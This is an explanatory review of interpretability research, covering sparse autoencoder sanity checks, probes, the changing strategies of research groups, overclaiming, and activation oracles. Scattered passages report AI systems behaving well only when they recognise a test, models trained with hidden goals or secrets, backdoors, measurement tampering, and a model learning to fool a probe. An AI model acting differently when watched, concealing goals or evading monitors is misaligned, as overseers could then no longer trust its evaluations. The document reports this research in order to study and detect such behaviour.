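A random network can pass because language is already sparse. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of properties, only a few of which are present in any given text, and each column of D is one property's direction. A layer of random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same sparse z still describes the activation, and a sparse autoencoder can recover it. The nonlinear steps in real networks seemed to preserve the sparsity or even increase it in the researchers' small experiments.

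In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual score cannot distinguish a feature for the word "span" from one for an abstract idea, not that dictionaries learn nothing from trained models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested dictionaries on synthetic data whose true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. The dictionaries were trained under ideal conditions, with exactly 3,200 entries and about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions,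 and one of the three found only 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent, so the failure is not inherent in the method. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones.

For real language models the true features are unknown, so the team compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed at random values. In a third, each decoder direction could change, but only if its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

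| Test | Constrained dictionaries | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and 0.6 to a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304-dimensional space of the smaller Gemma model, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A dictionary under that constraint can therefore learn a lot. This objection does not apply to the versions with frozen parts, which also stayed competitive. If the standard tests measured whether a dictionary had found the model's features, those versions should have done much worse.

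### Contests with simpler methods

In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether a dictionary with missing or unstable features could still be the best tool for detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful features would handle unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary linear probe trained on the raw activations. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. A probe restricted to about 20 dictionary features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct evidently contained information about harmful intent.

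Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 on a much wider set of tasks. Across 113 yes-or-no classification problems, probes built on sparse autoencoders did not outperform standard logistic regression. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison to eight transcoders and found that the model's own strongest neurons performed at least as well as all of them.

The Golden Gate experiment had also made dictionaries look promising for steering. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on whether it follows the instruction and on whether it includes the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept scores zero. Even simple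 baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, and prompting the model to include the concept worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that poor labels were partly to blame. They used labels written by people instead of a language model, running posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 and looking for features whose activity matched the tags users had chosen, such as "baseball". A feature had to be active on most posts with the tag and few without it, and show signs of affecting the model's output. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It still scored below prompting, but Jørgensen and Hansen consider that comparison unfair because developers train such models to follow instructions.

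The result shows that some dictionary features steer much better than the original benchmark suggested. But the comparison favours these features in two ways. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between features and tags on each site, whereas an engineer usually has a concept in mind and cannot swap it for one that the dictionary represents well. They also tuned the intervention strength for each feature, while the original benchmark used one strength for all.

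Successful steering also says little about how much of the model a dictionary explains. In the standard procedure, researchers change one feature, rebuild the activation and then add the original error back:

new activation = x̂ (with the feature changed) + (x − x̂)

The dark matter passes through untouched, so the model stays fluent even if the dictionary explains only part of what it is doing.

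### Error nodes in attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one layer. To explain how one feature leads to another, researchers turned to transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation. Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in March 2025, use transcoders to trace how a model gets from a prompt to a single answer.

The method swaps the MLP layers for transcoder features and keeps the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on that prompt. The influence of one feature on another is then a product of activations and weights, which researchers can draw as an arrow in a graph. The transcoders do not reproduce the layers exactly, so the graph also needs error nodes. If an MLP layer added 10 units in some direction and the active features account for 7, an error node supplies the other 3. The graph then reproduces the model's output exactly, but no arrows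 lead into an error node, and its contents are unexplained.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap could have failed, so it is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. Jack Lindsey and colleagues wrote in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples came from that quarter, and even these graphs describe only part of the computation.

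A graph's replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through features rather than error nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski used it to compare transcoders with graphs built directly from neurons. Google's public transcoders scored higher than neurons when between 10 and 100 units were active per token, but TopK transcoders did not. In later layers, copies of single neurons made up at least 40 per cent of graph nodes for all but one of the transcoders they tested.

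### Searching without a target

Defenders of dictionaries consider it decisive that in each of these contests, somebody had already named the concept. With labelled examples of harmful messages, a probe can learn exactly the distinction the engineer wants, while a detector built on a dictionary can use only the information the dictionary has kept. Kenny Peng and colleagues made this argument in 2025 in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Nanda's team makes a similar distinction between known and unknown concepts.

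Templeton and colleagues offer some support for it. For a few concepts, they built probes from the same handful of examples used to pick out a feature, by subtracting the activations on examples without the concept from those on examples with it. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most, and most failed to steer the model where the feature had succeeded. The team cautioned that these were only a few cases with very little data, which is where a probe is weakest. Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests on two-word phrases offer similar support, because transcoder features found the phrases far more cleanly than neurons did. Neurons did better in Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts model, which has many more of them, but the strongest example still contained the right phrase for only 20.1 per cent of phrases.

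Using a dictionary for discovery requires a baseline, as using it for detection does. A language model that reads a thousand transcripts can also suggest what is odd about them, and so can a researcher who looks through neurons. A fair comparison would count how many suggestions from each source hold up in a later test, for the same amount of work. Without that comparison, a striking feature shows that a dictionary can find something interesting, but not that it does so better than the other methods.

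A dictionary with gaps is still useful for discovery, since a missing feature means only a missed lead. The gaps matter when a researcher wants to report that a model lacks something, such as a concept of its own shutdown or a plan to deceive. A search of Anthropic's largest dictionary for the London boroughs would have missed about four in ten, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all.

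## What research groups did when results disappointed

When results disappoint, a research group has to decide whether to repair the method, switch to another, or work on something else. Several groups have publicly explained which results led them to change their plans and what else influenced their decisions.

### Google DeepMind keeps the tool and drops the goal

In 2024 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do basic research on the autoencoders. The team hoped for a readable description of any activation, which would have made most other interpretability work easier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team concentrated on raising reconstruction scores.

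Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who announced the change of course in March 2025, then asked what dictionaries could already do. They reasoned that a technique that would one day help with hard problems should make something new possible today. They expected dictionaries to do well at detecting harmful requests, but a simple linear probe did better. The public dictionaries had been trained on ordinary text, so the team trained them further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap.

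They called these results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They changed direction because other groups had found similar failures too, in probing, in steering, and in making models forget dangerous knowledge. The few clear successes came on narrow tasks with simple concepts, such as recognising the patterns programmers use to search text. Any one failure might reflect a badly chosen task, but the team argued that if dictionaries were a great advance, researchers should not have struggled so much to find a task where they beat the baseline. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise reports that its researchers wanted dictionaries to win and repeatedly saw promising results, which disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

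Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them for investigating puzzling behaviour. During the project, the team had used the features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Removing these differences may have helped the probe, which could otherwise have learned to rely on them. The team thought that simpler methods would probably have found the problem too, given more time.

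In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team gave up the larger goal of reverse-engineering neural networks almost completely. It cited technical obstacles and disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, both its own and other people's. The team also thought that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive fairly soon, and that its members' skills would be useful on other safety problems. It now gives exploratory projects about two weeks before checking whether they have produced anything it can test.

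The clearest products of this approach in 2026 are the probes Google runs in Gemini to detect cyber-attacks. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues had predicted that probes could monitor models with little compute, and one of them, János Kramár, led the work on Gemini. The probes meet the team's new standard because they do an important job and have measurable error rates, but they would not have met the old one, since they do not explain how Gemini represents a cyber-attack.

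### Redwood Research stops

Redwood Research changed course earlier and went further. In 2022 its researchers published the circuit for choosing the right name and causal scrubbing, a method for scoring explanations. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that late that year they used causal scrubbing to score explanations that various people had proposed over the years. The scores were much lower than they expected, and they felt that the literature had given them an exaggerated impression of how well researchers understood these models.

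Greenblatt tried to explain how small language models, with two to four layers, choose between predicting "is" and "was". He picked this choice because it accounts for a relatively large part of their error, not because it looked easy to explain. He rewrote the models as a sum of terms, starting with the effects of single words, then of pairs, then of groups of three. He found many small rules that adjusted one another. For example, one slightly increased the attention given to capitalised words, and another subtracted part of that effect. The only obvious way to reproduce the models' predictions was to train another model.

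Suppose a researcher finds one rule, strengthens it, and sees "was" become more likely. The rule does influence the choice, but it may supply only a tenth of the effect, leaving the rest unexplained. Greenblatt thinks people often overestimate how much they have explained because they choose behaviours and components that are easy to explain and do not report what share of the effect they have found.

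Nanda's team similarly thinks that large models contain some clear structure that drives their main behaviour and a long tail of messier rules that also affects performance. The team decided to see how much it could do with the clear structure. Redwood had wanted to explain the whole choice, so the same kind of finding counted as a failure.

In December 2022 Shlegeris considered whether the work was still worth the effort. He and Greenblatt listed problems that might require access to a model's internals, and for most of them the sensible first project did not involve human-understandable explanations. In 2023 they looked for settings in which internals should give an advantage. Simple methods did best in two of them, detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and detecting when a model tampers with the measurements people use to check its work.

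Redwood has since worked mainly on AI control, which studies how developers can prevent serious harm even from a model working against them. Shlegeris says Redwood should not have done interpretability at all. He says its main mistake once it did was to demand too early that each project serve a distant goal, instead of reporting whatever looked interesting, like biologists with the first microscope. He still thinks interpretability research can be worthwhile for other reasons. Greenblatt sees promise in research that studies how models make decisions but does not trace individual components.

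### OpenAI changes its method

OpenAI has stayed in the field but changed what it studies several times. Its researchers moved from the sentiment neuron to automated labels for neurons, and then to dictionaries. Gao's team has since begun training new models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others.

Each change in method fits a weakness in the work before it. Few of the neuron labels scored well, and dictionary features were expected to be easier to label. Larger dictionaries then seemed unlikely to remove the remaining error, and a model with few connections might not need a dictionary. Gao explained the latest change by saying that smaller circuits can now pass stricter tests, though only in models built for the purpose. OpenAI kept using automated labelling and applied it to dictionary features too.

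### Anthropic uses interpretability before release

Anthropic now uses interpretability in its audits of models before release. In one audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests. Making the tests more realistic would have been difficult because the model could spot text written by a language model, so Jack Lindsey's team instead subtracted the direction in the model's activations linked to being tested. Some misbehaviour then appeared. Nanda's team doubts that the subtraction itself caused it, but considers the possibility important to check.

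According to Nanda's team, Lindsey's group of five starts with a puzzling behaviour or question and tries features, probes and steering until it has an explanation. The group uses an objective task to check the result at the end, but is wary of letting the task direct the research. It also took part in the audit of Claude Opus 4.5. The group's success suggests that researchers don't have to choose a measurable task before they start, though Nanda's team thinks less experienced researchers would be more likely to waste months working this way.

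Anthropic has also practised audits on a model with a planted goal. The auditors had access to the training data, which included a small share of obviously suspicious documents, so some could succeed with what was effectively a good text search. Greenblatt adds that the interpretability tools in such exercises have mostly needed to show which individual features were active, and that much weaker tools might have worked as well. These points weaken the audits as evidence that years of work on dictionaries were necessary, but they are not objections to the audits themselves, since an audit can use a lead from any source.

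Greenblatt fears that Anthropic is planning, without saying so clearly, to rely on interpretability to solve most safety problems. He thinks the field has moved too slowly for that, especially if AI advances as fast as many people at Anthropic expect. He and Shlegeris, both outsiders, accept that some of Anthropic's staff hold more moderate views. The audits fit those views because they use interpretability as one check among several, but Amodei's aim of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 fits the view that worries Greenblatt.

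### Goodfire bets on training

Goodfire released sparse autoencoders for a version of Llama 3.3 in January 2025. Google DeepMind lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders in March, and Goodfire announced $50 million in new funding in April. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes Goodfire's later plan to use interpretability to control what a model learns.

A model trained on maths solutions written in a pirate's voice would get better at maths but also start to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses dictionary features to split the change that each text would make to the model into labelled parts, so that a developer can keep the maths and reject the pirate voice. Deleting the pirate directions from the update does not work, because the model still learns the style in another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem.

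Goodfire admits that its plan depends on how well it can interpret models. It says that sparse autoencoders miss much of the structure in activations, and it is developing parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights. Developers cannot choose to reject a concept that the decomposition misses. But the plan also lets Goodfire measure progress by testing whether its tools make training produce the intended result.

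In one early test, Goodfire used a probe to reward a model for avoiding false statements. A model could learn to fool such a probe without becoming more accurate, so the researchers ran the probe on a copy of the model that training could not change. They reported that the trained model made fewer false statements and that the probe still worked on it. Anthropic uses interpretability as an independent check before releasing a model, and using it in training could still make such checks less reliable. Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another, and says the problem needs more work.

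Goodfire's current services are closer to Google's. According to Latent Space, they include lightweight probes and safety filters that run while a model is answering. Both groups therefore rely on probes in practice, although Goodfire is committed to the ambitious programme and Google's team has given it up.

### What a change of course shows about a method

The groups gave four kinds of reason, and only two of them are evidence about the method itself.

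| Stated reason | Example | What it shows about the method |
|---|---|---|
| The method did badly on its own test | Redwood's low scores for published explanations | Those explanations left out much of the behaviour |
| A simpler method won | Google DeepMind's test of harmful requests | The method is a poor choice for that task |
| There is too little time | Google DeepMind's view that AGI may come soon | Nothing about whether it would work eventually |
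| The group's skills are worth more elsewhere | Google DeepMind's move to other safety problems | Nothing about whether it works |

When researchers change employers, their old organisation can also appear to have given up on a method that they may still be pursuing elsewhere. Apollo Research began with the bet that examining a model's internals as well as its behaviour would give stronger assurance than testing behaviour alone. Its *18-month update* (2024) still lists research on both. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan (June 2025) introduced Sharkey, one of Apollo's founders, as a researcher at Goodfire who had recently left Apollo. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes work on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own aims), monitoring and governance. But Sharkey and Bushnaq describe parameter decomposition as work that Sharkey's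 team began at Apollo and continued at Goodfire, where Sharkey announced new results in May 2026.

The decisions were also not independent, since Nanda's team named Shlegeris and Greenblatt among the people who had influenced its thinking. The two groups' similar conclusions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Temperament may have mattered too. Shlegeris says that he and Greenblatt were more willing than Anthropic's researchers or Nanda to dwell on a goal they had missed.

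Money could influence a group's decision to stay or leave. Nanda's team denies that it changed course to prove its value to Google, and says it has a good deal of freedom to choose its work. Goodfire's business depends on the field's success, and Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it a commercial advantage, so their decisions to stay are no better evidence than another group's decision to leave.

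The most useful part of a group's explanation is a result that others can check. Google DeepMind published its comparison with the linear probe, and other researchers have found similar results on other tasks. Greenblatt never published most of his interpretability research, including the study of "is" and "was". He also used models with an altered design that made them easier to take apart, and he cautions that his findings may not fully apply to larger models.

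## Why overclaiming recurs

Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders have little in common technically, but researchers overstated what each showed in similar ways. Six habits recur in these episodes, and they mislead careful people because the false results they produce look the same as true ones.

### Six habits that produce convincing false results

An example chosen to show what a neuron responds to can look unlike all the images it represents. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a neuron that responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal image may return a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all static. But if each of an image's 10,000 pixels typically differs from grey by one unit, real static is almost always about 100 units away from the square, so a researcher who saw only the square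 would misname the neuron.

Without controls, researchers can miss what produced a finding. Abdelhalim and colleagues used BERT's word vectors to predict people's ratings of what words mean, then replaced the ratings with differences in word length. They report that the predictions still correlated highly with these numbers, which don't measure meaning, so a high correlation was poor evidence that the vectors held meanings.

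People also judge explanations by whether they look right. Saliency maps that traced an object's outline gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear regardless of whether or not it was true", as Leavitt and Morcos put it. A better test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. In a 2017 experiment that Leavitt and Morcos cite, saliency maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures. A 2020 study found only a weak benefit.

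A researcher who tests on only one dataset can mistake one property for another if the two always occur together in it. Suppose every honest reply in the dataset is formal and every dishonest reply is informal. A direction that separates the two groups may then track formality rather than honesty, and further tests on the same examples cannot reveal the mistake.

Researchers make a similar error about a network's internals when they mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose an early layer recognises the names of weapons and sends that signal to a later layer and, by a separate route, to the components that produce refusals. A probe on the later layer will predict refusals accurately, although overwriting that layer would not affect the refusals.

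The sixth habit is presenting one explanation when several fit the evidence equally well. It is the hardest to catch because the conclusion can be wrong even when every experiment is sound.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the photographs. The analysis tested each small volume of the brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test, about ten will pass. The demonstration contributed to a wider re-examination of brain-imaging methods.

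*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to contain nothing relevant. In its simplest example, a copy of BERT with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlate with whether the review is favourable, and a probe trained on them predicts this better than chance.

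The proposed check is to run the same probe on the trained network and on many random copies, and to compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. In a larger test on film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. A third test favoured the trained model more clearly. Probes read the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model, and by the final layers they did better on the trained model than on versions with random weights above the word vectors.

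The parallel with the salmon is imperfect because a dead salmon takes in nothing from a photograph, while a random network receives the whole sentence and passes much of it on. A probe that finds nouns in a random network has therefore found something real, and the error is to attribute it to training. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the salmon's result but not this error.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more broadly that a network's computation often fits more than one explanation, as in the imaginary model with two identical circuits that Wang and colleagues described. In a smaller example, two internal units, A and B, both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B or both reproduces every output, and preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied.

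More experiments can distinguish the circuits. If a researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. This works because the researcher knows which units to force. Finding such experiments is an open problem in large networks, where backup components may act only on some inputs.

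The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers would first state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. The best explanation e then minimises

L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the chosen measure of error. Researchers would report how much error remains, how far the explanation changes with different data or random seeds, and how it compares with explanations of random networks. If several explanations tie, they would report all of them. Many of these checks are cheap because they reuse saved activations. A researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers would be able to see the choice.

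### An audit of claims

Joshi and colleagues used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence to try to measure how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. The first rung covers associations, such as a probe that predicts refusals. The second covers interventions, such as an edit that changes how often a model refuses. The third covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on a particular prompt if an activation had been different.

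The team collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. For each claim, a language model assigned one rung to the method and one to the wording. The claim counted as a potential overclaim if the wording was on a higher rung than the method. For example, activation patching is on the second rung, but calling the result "the circuit" implies that the circuit is unique, a claim the team placed on the third.

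In the main analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 rated 53.5 per cent of the claims as potential overclaims in an interactive session with human oversight. Seven models then rated the same claims using a fixed prompt.

| Rater | Potential overclaims (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4 |
| Mistral Large | 65.6 |

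Claude Opus 4.5 differed from its own earlier rating by almost 12 points. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the seven models scored 0.56 on the rung of the wording, below the team's preset threshold of 0.6. They agreed better, at 0.66, about what the methods could show. All the raters were probably trained on much of the same literature, so their agreement could reflect shared errors.

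The score can depend on how one word is defined. The instructions to the raters put "encodes" on the third rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. A probing study that says a layer "encodes" tense therefore overclaims by two rungs under the instructions but not under the checklist. When the team stopped counting 12 claims that depended only on such conventional wording, the main figure fell to 47 per cent.

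Humans checked 43 of the claims, and the papers were not a random sample. The audit is decent evidence that strong wording is common in the field, but the percentage is too unstable to quote alone and does not measure how many findings are false. One claim used to calibrate the raters, that an algorithm had been fully reverse-engineered, counted as an overclaim although several groups had replicated the paper's findings. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

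### Early warnings

Researchers have warned about these habits for about as long as the methods have existed. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, which gave their claims a "quasi-scientific character". He distinguished transparency, or knowing how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which may tell people something useful without describing the mechanism. Discussing the European Union's proposed right to explanation, he argued that an explanation should rest on falsifiable propositions.

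*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) extended the criticism to machine learning in general. Lipton and Steinhardt admitted that they had fallen into the same patterns and probably would again, and they said that a paper was not bad just because it showed one. Leavitt and Morcos brought the criticism back to interpretability in 2020. Researchers had by then fixed many faults in particular saliency methods, but Leavitt and Morcos asked what had allowed those faults to arise. Some researchers who found faults had designed replacements that turned out to have serious limitations of their own.

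The warnings may have had some effect. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal and mechanistic research now states weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses more often than the work Leavitt and Morcos criticised did. But it also finds that current causal explanations still fall short of properly falsifiable claims, which would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success.

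Incentives are one reason the habits persisted. Researchers can publish a new method, but adding a control can only hurt a paper's chances, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found that most explainability papers at leading conferences proposed new methods. But the audit is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that researchers exaggerate in abstracts to win readers. The rate of potential overclaims was 53.3 per cent in abstracts and 52.9 per cent elsewhere. These similar rates fit better with shared vocabulary than with salesmanship, although researchers also want attention for the whole paper.

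Pictures and names spread further than the conditions under which they were accurate. An attention diagram may draw a line from "Labradoodle" to "dog", but Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers, the vector at each position had become a mixture of several words, so the diagram's labels no longer described what the model was comparing. People also remember a name such as "sentiment neuron" long after they forget which texts the researchers used.

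Overclaiming probably recurs mainly because of the lack of ground truth. If an image classifier calls a cat a dog, researchers can catch the error by checking the photograph's label. They rarely have such a label for an explanation, so a wrong explanation can go undetected, despite calls for more rigor, until somebody designs a test for it.

### Agents without an answer key

Language models now do some interpretability research, but scoring their work requires correct explanations to compare against, and these are missing. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of circuits from six published analyses. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and revised the hypotheses, using 14 tool calls on average. GPT-5 then judged whether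 the agent's descriptions matched those of the human researchers.

The agent looked competitive with the experts, but so did a baseline in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered once. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or a score based only on final answers did not measure what they added.

The published answers were not always right either. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the word-piece just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the team checked 150 examples of varied text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42 per cent of them. Scoring the agent strictly against the published label would have penalised it for a justified doubt.

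Like GPT-5, Claude already knew the published name-completion circuit. This was easy to miss because the agent never said it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes. To test whether it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled numbers into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell sharply only when more than 70 per cent of the mixture was scrambled. The agent must therefore have used the results to some extent, but its good scores with less noise could have come from memory or from a pattern still visible in the data.

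The team also proposed a score that needs no published answer to compare against. It assumes that if two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. Heads that experts had grouped together were more interchangeable than heads grouped at random, and the agent's groups usually fell in between. The score can show that some heads belong together, but not that the description of their shared job is correct.

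### Room for claims that fail

A common reply to these criticisms is that exploratory science needs room for claims that later fail. Shlegeris made a version of it when he regretted that Redwood had not simply reported whatever looked interesting. The critics mostly agree. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential to understanding, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist should not discourage exploration. A bold claim can even help, as the label "sentiment neuron" did by giving later researchers something definite to test.

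This reply holds for guesses that authors present as guesses, but in the audit, the main rater's notes recorded an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 potential overclaims.

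## Whether new methods face the old tests sooner

The table gives the dates of each episode's main claim and main correction, to help judge whether corrections now come faster. "Others" means researchers who did not propose the method.

| Method | Claim | Correction | Test | Who ran it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2013 | 2018 | Randomising weights and labels | Others | Checks on a visible cue that the engineer already suspects |
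| LIME and SHAP | 2016 | 2019 | Hiding a biased classifier from the explainer | Others | Leads for debugging |
| Neuron labels | 2017 | 2021 | Comparing a neuron's top sentences across datasets | Others | Labels for strong activations |
| Influence functions | 2017 | 2020 | Retraining without the chosen examples | Others | Estimates for small changes to a finished model |
| Probes | 2018 | 2019 | Random tags | Researchers who used probes | Cheap monitors with measured error rates |
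| Activation patching | 2022 | 2023 | Comparing where tracing finds a fact with where editing works | Others | Claims about the effect of one intervention |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | 2025 | Random networks and simple probes | Makers and others | Searches for unknown concepts |
| Question-answering verbalisers | 2024 | 2025 | Answering from the input text alone | Others | Some reading of facts absent from the input |
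| Natural language autoencoders | 2026 | 2026 | Checking descriptions against the input text | Makers | Themes that other methods confirm |

The four oldest claims stood for three to five years before they were corrected, and the five newest for two years or less. Some of this difference comes from the choice of dates. The gap for LIME and SHAP doubles from three years to six if their correction is dated to the impossibility theorem of 2022. For neuron labels, using the first deletion experiments, in 2019, halves the gap from four years to two.

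The 2026 cut-off matters more, because a claim from 2024 can show a gap of at most two years, and any later correction is missing from the table. The table also omits methods that nobody has refuted, whether because they are sound or because nobody has tried. Popular methods attract testers, so shorter gaps may reflect a larger field more than better testing habits.

It is more informative to ask how long researchers take to apply a known test to a new method. Adebayo and colleagues published the randomisation test for saliency maps in 2018, and Heap and colleagues applied it widely to sparse autoencoders in January 2025. That seven-year gap overstates the delay, because sparse autoencoders for language models attracted wide attention only in 2023. Anthropic's team also ran a version of the test on its one-layer model before publishing that year, but researchers did not repeat it as they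 scaled the method up. Korznikov and colleagues added partly random autoencoders as a baseline only in 2026.

### Language models that read activations

The newest methods train a language model, called an activation verbaliser, to describe another model's activations in words. Its output is readable in a way that neurons and dictionaries are not, but a model fluent enough to describe an activation can also make up a plausible description.

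Critics tested early activation verbalisers before the best-known ones appeared. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) examined whether verbalisers reveal anything that a reader of the prompt would not already know. It used questions from earlier evaluations, such as the currency of a country named in the prompt. One verbaliser, trained to answer questions about activations, averaged 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B, the same score as the language model got from only the prompt and the question. On a second model, Ministral, the verbaliser scored 0.61 and the language model given only the text scored 0.68.

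Li and colleagues then taught a model facts about invented people and their tastes, which the verbalisers could not already know. The verbalisers scored zero on all six kinds of question. In the reverse experiment, the verbaliser had learned the invented facts and the model under study had not. A verbaliser that faithfully reported the model's knowledge should have found none of these facts, but the trained verbaliser scored between 0.12 and 0.45. Guessing from a short list of learned answers might explain the lowest scores but hardly the highest, so the verbaliser was probably reporting what it had learned itself. The experiments used models with about 8 billion weights and mostly tested question answering.

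### Activation Oracles

Three months later, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, presented a more broadly trained verbaliser. They run the target model on a prompt and save its activations at one layer. The oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, receives a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" together with one placeholder token for each saved activation. Early in the oracle's processing, the method adds the saved vector v to the oracle's own activation h at that placeholder:

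h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer it came from. Training used about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions hidden in a prompt, some were yes-or-no classification questions, and in the rest, the oracle had to predict the text before or after an activation.

The main tests used models that conceal information. In one, the target model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four such auditing tasks, it matched or beat every competing method, including those that only prompt the model.

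Karvonen and colleagues also answered the September critique by rebuilding its test with 100 fictional people, each randomly assigned ordinary tastes such as pizza or mancala. Given a prompt with only the person's name, oracles for the open models identified about 14 per cent of the facts, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained reader. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. This is decent evidence that oracles can read something beyond the prompt, but the test is easier than one with invented tastes because every possible answer is already familiar to the oracle.

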